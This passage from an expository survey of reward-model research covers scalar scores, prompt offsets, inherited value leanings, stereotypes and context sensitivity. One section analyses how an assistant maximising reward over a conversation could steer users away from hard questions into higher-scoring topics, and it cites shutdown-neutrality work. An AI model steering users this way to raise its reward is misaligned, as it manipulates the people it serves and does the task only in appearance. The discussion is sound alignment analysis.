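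One objection is that the policy has to write something even when values are incomparable. People in that position still make choices, and a score might represent only the choice. Under the usual training objective, equal scores leave the relative probabilities of two replies where the starting policy had them, which handles incomparability quite well. But exact ties are rare, and optimisation exploits small score differences that may be unrelated to the values in conflict.

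Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness. Next, they weigh the standards against each other as far as the context allows, which may leave some options unranked. Then they decide. A scalar reward can represent the result of the second stage when all the options are ranked, but it doesn't record the separate evaluations or show when options are unranked. A range of values for each reply could show which replies are unranked, if the model treated overlapping ranges that way.

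A single number also leaves out reasons. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this point into a broader critique of preferences. Zhi-Xuan is a core contributor to both papers. They point out that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Similarly, a labeller who prefers the blunt reply for Sam's editor may care about candour, be in a hurry, or dislike long replies.

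A ranking also cannot represent one value as supporting another, as when someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. When two groups disagree about free speech, one may appeal to the search for truth and the other to human dignity. They could argue about those reasons and perhaps revise their views, but a preference model records only their opposite rankings, as it would if they differed in taste.

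Edelman and colleagues also object that preference models reduce social meaning to private benefit. Bowing shows respect where that custom exists. A utility theorist can explain a bow by assigning the person a reward for bowing, but this leaves out the custom that makes the movement a greeting. The objection is weaker against a score that measures how well a response fits an assistant's role. A reward model could score a respectful greeting highly because it had learned what counts as respectful, without assuming that anyone enjoys bowing.

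Similarly, the absence of reasons from the score doesn't show that the reward model lacks them. The score is only the model's output, and the network that computes it may represent honesty, trust and the connection between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts by imitating text.

Reducing a preference to a single score makes mistakes harder to detect. Suppose that one reward model prefers the blunt reply to Sam's editor because it is useful, and another because it is short. If the two agree on every training pair, a developer can't tell them apart from their labels and scores, but they will disagree when the useful reply is long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about people, arguing that without knowing someone's reasons, one can't predict how their preferences extend to new options in ways they would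 endorse.

Edelman and colleagues also think that writing the values down is not enough. They give the example of a model that is instructed to be helpful and is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. Being helpful might mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas, and the instruction doesn't specify which. They want "thick" models of value, which give values and norms enough structure to distinguish them from passing wants and to support reasoning about conflicts. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the other person might explain when each should take priority. An adviser needs something similar in Sam's case, where respect may call for bluntness with a writer on a deadline and tact with an anxious friend.

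In Moral Graph Elicitation, an existing method, people say in interviews what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice. For a Christian girl who asks a chatbot about an abortion, they might name kindness or support rather than a slogan for either side. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They identify what a scalar omits but have not yet shown that a structured alternative would give Sam's friend better advice.

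### Scores from different prompts

A remaining problem comes directly from the Bradley-Terry formula. Take any reward r and add a number that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The offset c(x) can be 5 for one prompt and −20 for another. For two replies to the same prompt, it cancels:

$$r'(x,y) - r'(x,y') = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

The rewards r and r′ predict the same choices and give the same training loss. A developer can't tell from any number of comparisons which reward is right, as long as both replies in each pair answer the same prompt.

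This is harmless when the developer optimises each prompt separately. The best reply stays the best, and so does the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting. With the offset added, the earlier formula for that policy becomes:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

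The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in every term and cancels. Sam's editor would get the same advice even if the reward model scored every reply to editors 100 points higher.

The offset matters when someone compares replies to different prompts, for example to select the best tenth of a large dataset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well reward models do this, using 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four replies to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 replies. Each model's top-scoring 30% had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

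They then removed most of each prompt's offset by subtracting the average score of other replies to the same prompt. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected replies fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The offsets therefore contained useful information. Three of the six models had learned from pairwise comparisons, whose loss does not constrain the offset, and two of those three had the largest falls. Each model uses the same network to score every prompt, so what it learns about good replies to one prompt probably carries over to other prompts and gives the offsets some meaning.

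But the offsets weren't reliable. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores.

Training directly on the ratings helped. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on groups of four replies, with or without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models with this term selected replies rated 0.118 points higher across prompts than the models without it. They were slightly worse at ranking replies within a prompt, with 75.3% accuracy against 76.1%, so a benchmark that compares replies only within prompts would have favoured the models without the term. In a preliminary test, the researchers found no benefit from using the better selection to train another model. The ratings measured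 helpfulness, so the study doesn't show whether scores for tact are comparable between an editor's prompt and a friend's.

Offsets could do more damage in a system that influences which prompt comes next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant with a reward R(s, c), where s is the current state and c is now the context, such as the user's instruction. Within each context, the assistant tries to do what the user asked. But if it also plans ahead over a whole conversation, it maximises the sum:

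$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

The assistant can increase that sum by spending more time in contexts with high rewards, so it has an incentive to move the user into them and keep them there.

Suppose the best advice about Sam's draft scores 1 per turn and the best help with spelling scores 3. Over ten turns, an assistant that keeps advising on the draft scores 10 in total. An assistant that spends the first turn changing the subject, which scores 0, and then corrects spelling for nine turns scores 27. If we subtract 4 from the score of every reply to a spelling request, the spelling replies keep the same ranking, but the assistant that changes the subject now scores −9. The labels fit both sets of scores equally well, so they don't determine whether the assistant steers the user away from the hard question.

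More accurate offsets wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid difficult advice. If people rate spelling help higher because it is easier to do well, a reward model that correctly learned their average ratings would still reward the assistant for avoiding difficult advice. The information that helped the models in *Poolwise* select good replies could strengthen this incentive.

Much ordinary chatbot training avoids the problem because the developer chooses the prompts and the policy earns a reward for one reply at a time. A developer who trains on long conversations could have labellers compare whole conversations that begin with the same request and mark down one that drifted to spelling. Any offset for the opening request would then cancel again. But whole conversations are harder to judge than single replies, and labellers may not notice subtle steering.

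As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making the assistant's preferences incomplete. They treat the sequence of contexts and the times when the context changes as a fixed schedule. The assistant ranks any two courses of action that share a schedule, but has a preferential gap between courses with different schedules. It would still try to give the best advice about Sam's draft while that is the subject, but would have no consistent tendency to change the subject. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on AI systems that neither seek nor resist shutdown.

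A classic objection to gaps is that they let an agent trade itself into a worse position. An assistant with a gap between kindness and honesty could swap a corrected tactful reply for a blunt one, then swap the blunt one for an uncorrected tactful reply. Each swap is allowed, but the uncorrected tactful reply is worse than the corrected one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

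They don't claim that gaps are the only solution, since a developer could instead balance rewards across contexts or keep each system's task narrow. They also admit nobody knows how to build preferences with such gaps into large systems. Thornley and others have a reinforcement learning scheme for the shutdown case, but it may not work for changes of context. Gaps may also make advice worse, because a good adviser sometimes ought to change the context. Asking how the person knows Sam could turn a vague request into a clear one from an editor, but an assistant with no preference between the two schedules would have no reason to ask.

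## What reward models keep from pretraining

A reward model benefits from the social knowledge in its base model only if that knowledge affects the score. Researchers can test whether the base model affects scores by building reward models on different base models and training them on the same comparisons. If the comparisons alone determined the scores, the reward models would all give the same ones. In practice their scores differ, partly in which values they favor. But a value inherited from the base model may apply to everyone in the same way, in which case it doesn't help the reward model distinguish Sam's editor from Sam's friend.

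### Freedom and love

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Because reward models score answers rather than write them, the researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

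Two of the ten reward models came from one developer, who trained them on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" highest, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". Across all ten models, those with the same base tended to rank tokens more alike. Most of this similarity overlapped with how close the models were on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, but the base model still had a small effect of its own.

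Most of the models gave higher scores to words that are common in English, and many still did after the researchers adjusted for how positive the words were. This preference may also come from pretraining, though it doesn't reflect a value. A word's frequency is closely related to how probable a language model finds it, but has little to do with whether it is a good answer.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference more carefully in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They scored words from lists that psychologists had compiled, instead of the whole vocabulary. They worded the question 54 ways, asking for the best thing in half of them and the worst in the other half. One list covers "agency", the pursuit of individual goals, and includes words such as "success" and "skills". Another covers "communion", or relationships with others,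 and includes words such as "love" and "friends".

On a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words (about achievement) higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words (about relationships) lower. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. The Llama-based models therefore favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top tokens still included more communion words than agency words.

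The difference reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as one would expect if the models had different values and understood the question. But Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher in both cases. These differences look less like values than like preferences for certain words regardless of the question, which is the simplest form of the a(x) + b(y) pattern.

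Comparing these ten models alone can't establish that the base model caused the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, and the developers used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models that the reward models were built from.

### Tracing the lean to the base models

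They first compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the same words as answers. Gemma ranked communion words higher and Llama ranked agency words higher, and the pattern again reversed for answers naming the worst thing. Both the chat-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed this. The pretrained-only result matters more, because Google and Meta had already trained the chat versions on preferences of their own.

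They then used the difference between two language models to define a reward. The derivation of DPO's implicit reward applies to almost any pair of models. If the first model gives an answer probability p and the second gives it probability q, then log q − log p is, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, the reward that would turn the first model into the second. The formula therefore gives the answers a reward would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama.

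The raw log-ratio doesn't work well in practice because most of a vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever use as an answer. Suppose Gemma gives a fragment of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million. The log-ratio is 9.2, which is enormous, yet neither model would write the fragment. The researchers therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

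$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The code fragment now scores about 0.00000005. A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama has a log-ratio of only 1.39, but its weighted score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score and reverses the ranking. The weighted score picks out the differences that a user might notice, but it is no longer exactly the reward that would turn one model into the other.

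To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". They compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the copy and the original. The mixture-weighted log-ratio was one of the two that best recovered the ten words, and the researchers preferred it because it is symmetric.

Scoring tokens by the change from the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B to the chat-tuned Llama 3.2 3B put "Freedom" first among the roughly 85,500 tokens the models share and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a chat-tuned Gemma 2 model with a chat-tuned Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models, although the researchers checked pretrained-only versions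 for just one small pair.

### How much preference training removes

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same comparisons, with the same settings and the Bradley-Terry loss, so any systematic difference in the scores had to come from the starting models.

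Training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset narrowed the gap between the two reward models but did not close it. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, shrank over the first four, and then stabilised. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "families" and "compromises" higher.

The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did, and narrowing the gap between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 comparisons. The Skywork data, which developers have used to train some of the most popular open reward models, has fewer comparisons than that.

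A reward model built on a third starting model, Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the Llama-based model didn't shrink during training on the Skywork data, and the gap was still there after training on the largest set of 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may have preserved its leanings too, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training on that much data would fail to close the gap.

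The threshold of 100,000 is also specific to this set-up. To save computation, Christian and colleagues trained small add-on matrices and kept the network's own weights fixed. Training every weight might remove more of the inherited differences, or remove them sooner. They tracked only differences in agency and communion, and others might take more data to remove.

So much of the lean may survive partly because the replies in ordinary comparisons differ little in the values they express. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that language models express through each stage of training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on conversations with an earlier chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by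 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Standard preference training then changed opinions much less, because the chosen and rejected replies expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built comparisons whose replies clearly differed in values, preference training did shift the models' opinions.

Those results concern policies, but the same reasoning should apply to reward models. A comparison changes the head only through the difference between the two replies' hidden states. If both replies put equal weight on freedom, that difference contains little about freedom, and the comparison barely changes the inherited lean. If so, a developer who wanted to remove a lean would do better to collect comparisons between replies that differ on it than more of the usual kind.

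The results of Bhatia and colleagues also leave open how much reward models inherit from pretraining itself. Most reward models start from chat-tuned models, so they inherit the effects of supervised fine-tuning too. The agency and communion lean was already present in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, but other leanings may have entered later.

Some social bias in reward models probably comes from the preference data rather than the underlying language model. Christian and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with volunteers on a website that asks people which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 topics, but the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that harmlessness training caused this. Words for minority groups often appear in the hateful replies that labellers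 reject, so a reward model can learn to give the words themselves low scores, even in contexts where they aren't offensive.

### Following norms that the prompt leaves out

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models prefer conduct that follows a norm, which is a more direct test of whether they know how to behave than a preference for "love" over "freedom". They evaluated 27 models: 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies scored through implicit rewards. They examined five of the dedicated reward models in depth.

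One of their tests used Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories, each with a proper and an improper continuation. In one story, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, but his partner's is in the bathroom. He buys a new one and brushes his teeth at work in the proper continuation, and uses his partner's in the improper one. The dataset also states the norm, that people use only their own toothbrush, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez left it out of the prompt. The five reward models still scored the proper continuation higher in 88% to 95% of 1,000 pairs.

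The preference data are unlikely to have covered most of these situations, so much of this knowledge probably comes from pretraining. The reward model that Alizadeh and colleagues trained without human labels also suggests this. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't compare the reward models with their base models, so they can't say how much the preference data contributed.

The continuations also include consequences. When Jerry buys a toothbrush, he gets to work on time and a coworker compliments his teeth. When he uses his partner's, she ends the relationship and throws him out. A reward model could score the correct continuation higher because it ends happily, even if the model doesn't encode the norm. That would be closer to scoring satisfaction than appropriateness, and removing the consequences from the test would help distinguish the two.

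Not all the models were highly accurate, either. A Gemma-based reward model with 27 billion parameters, ranked second among the 27 models on RewardBench, chose the proper continuation only 65% of the time. A smaller Llama-based model from the same developer did so 91% of the time.

Some apparent failures had more to do with the prompt. On ETHICS, the benchmark that Alizadeh and colleagues also used, the five models did well on questions about justice, duties and character but close to chance on everyday morality and on which of two experiences is more pleasant. For everyday morality, the prompt asked whether the following action was morally acceptable, and the reply to be scored was a description of an action. A description is a strange answer to a yes-or-no question. When the researchers changed the prompt to an instruction to describe a morally acceptable action, accuracy rose sharply.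 They made a similar change to the questions about pleasantness:

| Reward model | Everyday morality, question | Everyday morality, instruction | Pleasantness, question | Pleasantness, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 56.8% | 97.6% | 49.7% | 69.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54.0% | 95.9% | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 39.4% | 99.6% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 89.3% | 97.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% |
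| Eurus-RM-7B | 67.5% | 97.4% | 50.6% | 78.7% |

The figures for everyday morality come from short, nearly identical descriptions, such as two versions of an action that differ in one detail. On long Reddit posts, the models scored near chance with either prompt.

INF-ORM-70B is the most striking case. It scored below chance at first, but distinguished acceptable from unacceptable actions almost perfectly once the prompt made that the task. A low score on a social test may therefore mean that the prompt didn't elicit knowledge the model has. This helps the pretraining argument only a little, because a user who asks what to tell Sam won't add an instruction to prefer the reply a good friend would give, and the reward model needs to apply the norm anyway.

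The models also did better on everyday morality than on pleasantness, even with the improved prompts. One might expect the opposite if reward models mainly measured individual satisfaction, but the morality pairs may be easier, since people can disagree about which of two mildly pleasant experiences is better.

### Inheriting stereotypes

Much of what people write about social roles is prejudiced, so a network that learns about those roles from text can easily learn the prejudice too. Elle, who co-wrote the 2026 study of inherited values, found stereotypes in all seven of the older reward models discussed earlier, though the stereotypes differed between models.

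Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models for stereotypes with StereoSet, which pairs a short context with a stereotypical sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. After a sentence about a professor who is a Hispanic man, the stereotypical continuation is that he came to the country illegally, and the contradicting one is that he is a legal citizen. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones. None significantly preferred the contradicting sentences in either category. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the contradicting sentences.

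An overall average can hide a reward model's biases. Skywork-8B preferred gender stereotypes 64% of the time and occupational ones 58% of the time, but it preferred the alternative to racial stereotypes 57% of the time and to religious ones 60% of the time. These biases largely cancel out in the average, so the model looks neutral overall, preferring the stereotype in 51% of all pairs.

Reward models that rank higher on RewardBench tend to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but this relationship disappears among models built on the same base model family. The family predicts stereotype avoidance better than the ranking does. This is consistent with reward models inheriting the tendency from their base models but doesn't prove it, since developers who build on the same family often use overlapping preference data.

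Other biases seem to come from individual training runs. In a test with pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, Skywork-8B scored the "he" version higher than the "she" version in 73% of pairs, while ArmoRM-8B, also built on Llama 3, did so in almost exactly half. Skywork-8B's figure fell to 61% when the prompt included an instruction to complete the sentence.

Removing stereotypes can also damage a reward model's use of context. Four of the five models preferred a stereotypical sentence that fitted the context to an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, as a reward model should when those are the only options. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes most strongly and preferred the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. OffsetBias-8B, another strong avoider, did so 69% of the time. These two models may have learned to give certain content low scores regardless of context, as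 seems to have happened with the words for minority groups.

When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B did use context, choosing the relevant sentence about 87% of the time. It also began to prefer stereotypes slightly overall, so its earlier apparent fairness had depended on the absence of that instruction.

### A lean and a contextual norm

The controlled experiments by Christian and colleagues leave little doubt that pretraining affects a reward model's scores. But the dispute over context-free utility depends on whether pretraining gives the model a general preference for the same kind of reply in every situation, or contextual norms that favour different replies in different situations.

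The two are easy to separate on paper. Write g for how far the blunt reply about Sam's draft scores above the tactful one. A reward model has one such gap when the prompt mentions Sam's editor and another when it mentions Sam's friend. The average of the two gaps is the lean, L, and the difference between them is the sensitivity to role, D:

$$L = \frac{g(\text{editor}) + g(\text{friend})}{2}, \qquad D = g(\text{editor}) - g(\text{friend})$$

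Each gap compares two replies to the same prompt, so any offset for the prompt cancels. The preferred reply reverses only if D is more than twice as large as L, ignoring signs. Here are three invented reward models:

| Reward model | Gap for the editor | Gap for the friend | Lean (L) | Sensitivity (D) | Better reply changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Second | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
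| Third | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | No |

The first two lean in opposite directions, but both give the editor and the friend the right advice. This difference would matter mainly when the prompt doesn't say who is asking, in which case the first would probably favour bluntness and the second tact. The third is sensitive to the role, but it leans too strongly for that to change its advice.

The studies of agency and communion measure how reward models differ in their lean toward one or the other. All 54 prompts ask about the best or worst thing in general and don't specify anyone's role. The answers do change between "best" and "worst", but that only requires a model to understand the question, not to know what suits an editor or a friend. An inherited lean is therefore compatible with context-free utility. A reward model that always valued freedom above love, whoever was asking, would be an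 almost perfect example of context-free utility.

It isn't even clear that favouring words about relationships makes a model kinder. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied policies in situations much like Sam's. Someone asks for an opinion of a cake or a poem, the prompt states the speaker's true rating out of five stars, and the model picks one of eight phrases for the speaker to use. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gives to being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about each of these.

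One study trained chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights the models placed on information and the listener's feelings shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model generally mattered more than the dataset or the method. This agrees with the findings on reward models. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did and usually less on the listener's feelings, even though the Qwen-based reward model in the other study had the strongest lean towards communion. The models differed in size and purpose, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it suggests that a reward model's score for the word "love" doesn't reliably predict how it will treat Sam's feelings.

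Murthy and colleagues also showed that a model can have a default lean and still respond to context. When they told commercial models to be informative or to make the listener feel good, the models' weights on those goals moved in the expected direction, and by more than people's do. But an explicit goal such as "Be kind" is an easier cue than a role such as "I'm Sam's friend," which requires the model to infer what friendship calls for.

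The Moral Stories result is closer to a contextual norm, because the model has to recognise proper conduct without being told the rule. But each story has only one situation, so the test measures a single gap and can't divide it into lean and sensitivity. A reward model could do well by giving low scores to descriptions of theft, lying and poor hygiene wherever they appear. Scoring the same continuations with the situations removed or swapped between stories would be an easy check. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the models would hardly be using the situation.

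### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would keep the replies fixed and change the situation so that the right answer changes. In Jerry's story, the replies could be "uses the toothbrush in the bathroom" and "buys a new one on the way to work", with no mention of consequences. In one prompt the toothbrush would belong to his partner, and in the other it would be his own spare. A reward model that always scored the first reply lower would get the second prompt wrong.

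Material for such a test exists. *NormBank* (2023), which is not the Norm Bank that Alizadeh and colleagues used, contains sets of situations in which a change of context makes the same behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows how to keep the edits small by replacing a stranger in a moral dilemma with a family member and leaving the physical consequences unchanged. That work tests language models, but a researcher could use a reward model to score replies to the same pairs of prompts. Changing irrelevant details, such as Sam's name, would show how much the scores move without good reason.

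To test whether sensitivity to role comes from pretraining, a researcher could repeat the controlled training of Christian and colleagues on several base models, using comparisons with every mention of a role removed. People who know the role would separately judge which reply is better for the editor and which for the friend. If D was large in the resulting reward models and matched those judgements, the sensitivity would have to come from the starting model, because the comparisons couldn't have taught it directly. Using versions that had only been pretrained would rule out chat tuning as the source.

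If D was small, the researcher could add comparisons that do mention roles, a few at a time, and count how many each model needed before its preferences reversed correctly. The reward head in the toy example needed only one. A real reward model that needed a few hundred would still be relying heavily on pretraining, while one that needed examples for every new role would have learned the norms mostly from its labels.

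## Whether scores change when the social situation changes

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples to test for preference reversals, where the better of two replies changes with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in the 1960s, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, but the second is better for a student entering a business competition.

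The dataset gives the context in two forms. A criterion is a short sentence describing what the reply should contain, such as nutritional facts and historical data. A scenario describes the person's situation, such as the nutrition class and its demanding instructor. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples. In a check on 100 of them, people chose the intended reply 97% of the time when given criteria and 95% when given scenarios.

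Every preference in the dataset reverses between its two contexts, so a model that ignores context chooses correctly about half the time. A general tendency to score theft or lying low might explain high scores on Moral Stories, but it wouldn't help on this dataset.

Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues argue that most preference labels are not basic in this sense, because further information could reverse them. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on the country.

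### Inferring the situation and judging within it

A reward model can score a response wrongly because it misidentifies the situation, or because it identifies the situation correctly but scores the response wrongly for that situation. Pitis and colleagues prove that the sizes of these two errors together set an upper bound on the model's total error.

Write Δ for how much better the blunt reply about Sam's draft is than the tactful one, averaged over everyone who might send the prompt. Write Δ_z for the same difference when the asker's situation is z, and p(z) for the share of askers in that situation. Hats mark the model's estimates, so that

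$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z)\,\Delta_z, \qquad \hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p(z)\,\hat\Delta_z$$

Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract the sum of p(z) times the model's estimated differences. The error splits into two parts, and taking absolute values gives the bound:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z) - \hat p(z)|$$

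The first sum is the error in judging within each situation. The second is the error in inferring the situation, which matters more where the model's judgments depend heavily on the situation.

Suppose 30% of the people who send the prompt are editors, for whom the blunt reply is better than the tactful one by 2, and 70% are friends, for whom it is worse by 2. On average, the blunt reply is worse by 0.8. A reward model treats the two groups as equally common and estimates the difference at 1.5 for editors and −1 for friends. Its overall estimate is 0.25, so it wrongly scores the blunt reply higher. The judging error is 0.85 and the inference error is 0.5. Their sum, 1.35, is indeed more than the actual error of 1.05. With the true shares, the model's overall estimate would be −0.25 and it would score the tactful reply higher, even though its estimates for both groups would still be too small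 in size.

The bound treats average utility as the right target, whereas ordinary pairwise training ranks replies by Borda count. An ordinary reward model also contains no explicit list of situations and their probabilities, so an experimenter cannot read the two errors directly from it, but can nearly remove the inference error by stating the context in the prompt.

### Stated criteria and described scenarios

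Pitis and colleagues did this with reward models and with language models that they prompted to rate replies. The table shows how often each preferred the intended reply:

| Model | No context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM, a reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained only | 49.6% | 72.6% | 66.9% |
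| Llama 3 70B, chat-tuned | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

If UltraRM's 77% accuracy holds for both scenarios in each pair, it reversed its preference correctly in at least 55% of the pairs. So a reward model's ranking of replies can change with the situation. UltraRM and Mistral RM learned from general preference data not designed to contain reversals.

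The ten-point gap between UltraRM's two scores is more worrying than either score, because models usually have to infer norms from scenarios. Someone asking about Sam's draft might mention that they edit the magazine, but they won't add that the frankest reply is the best one. A criterion only tests whether the model can follow instructions by finding the reply that matches a description, while a scenario requires it to know what the situation calls for. People lost only two points between the two forms, but GPT-4 Turbo lost fifteen.

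The pretrained-only version of Llama 3 did much worse than the chat-tuned version. It may contain as much information about nutrition classes and business competitions, but prompting it for a rating didn't bring that information out.

Models also ignored some contexts almost completely. The researchers took pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction saying that they were looking for bad examples, so poor replies should get higher ratings. With the instruction, UltraRM still preferred the reply that people had liked in 72% of pairs, compared with 77% without it, while GPT-4 Turbo preferred that reply in 39%. On another dataset, the same instruction lowered UltraRM's figure from 89% to 47%. This is weaker evidence about norms than the scenario results, because a developer might want a reward model that doesn't reward bad work on request.

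Another test on Chatbot Arena suggests that agreement with people's choices depends heavily on how well the context is inferred. The model trained on reversals agreed with 77.2% of people's choices when it saw no added context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies, agreement rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also knew which reply the person had chosen, and so could infer what they wanted, agreement rose to 90.9%. This last figure is inflated, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it.

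### Norms that the prompt leaves implicit

Even the scenarios in this dataset are easier than real life. The one about the nutrition class mentions "credible nutritional information and historical context," which is nearly the criterion. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such hints in *CRISP*. They collected 1,636 cultural norms and had language models write up to three situations for each. One model tried to work out the norm from the situation, while another checked that the text contained enough clues without stating the norm. They sent failures back for rewriting and discarded those that kept failing, which left 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures.

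To test a reward model, they had a language model write 16 replies to a question and let the reward model pick one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could see the relevant norm, rated the choice from 1 to 5. They also used CultureForest, a separate benchmark of social situations with its own scoring method. The table gives the average quality of the chosen replies:

| How the reply was chosen | CRISP's test set (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
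|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Skywork V2 (4B) | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM (27B) | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP's reward model (0.6B) | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP's reward model (4B) | 3.92 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models tested did worse than picking at random. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that five models, including INF-ORM-70B, chose the proper continuation in at least 88% of Moral Stories pairs. These results are compatible because Moral Stories contrasts decent conduct with plainly improper conduct, whereas CultureForest's 16 attempts by one language model are probably all polite, and choosing between them requires knowing the local norm.

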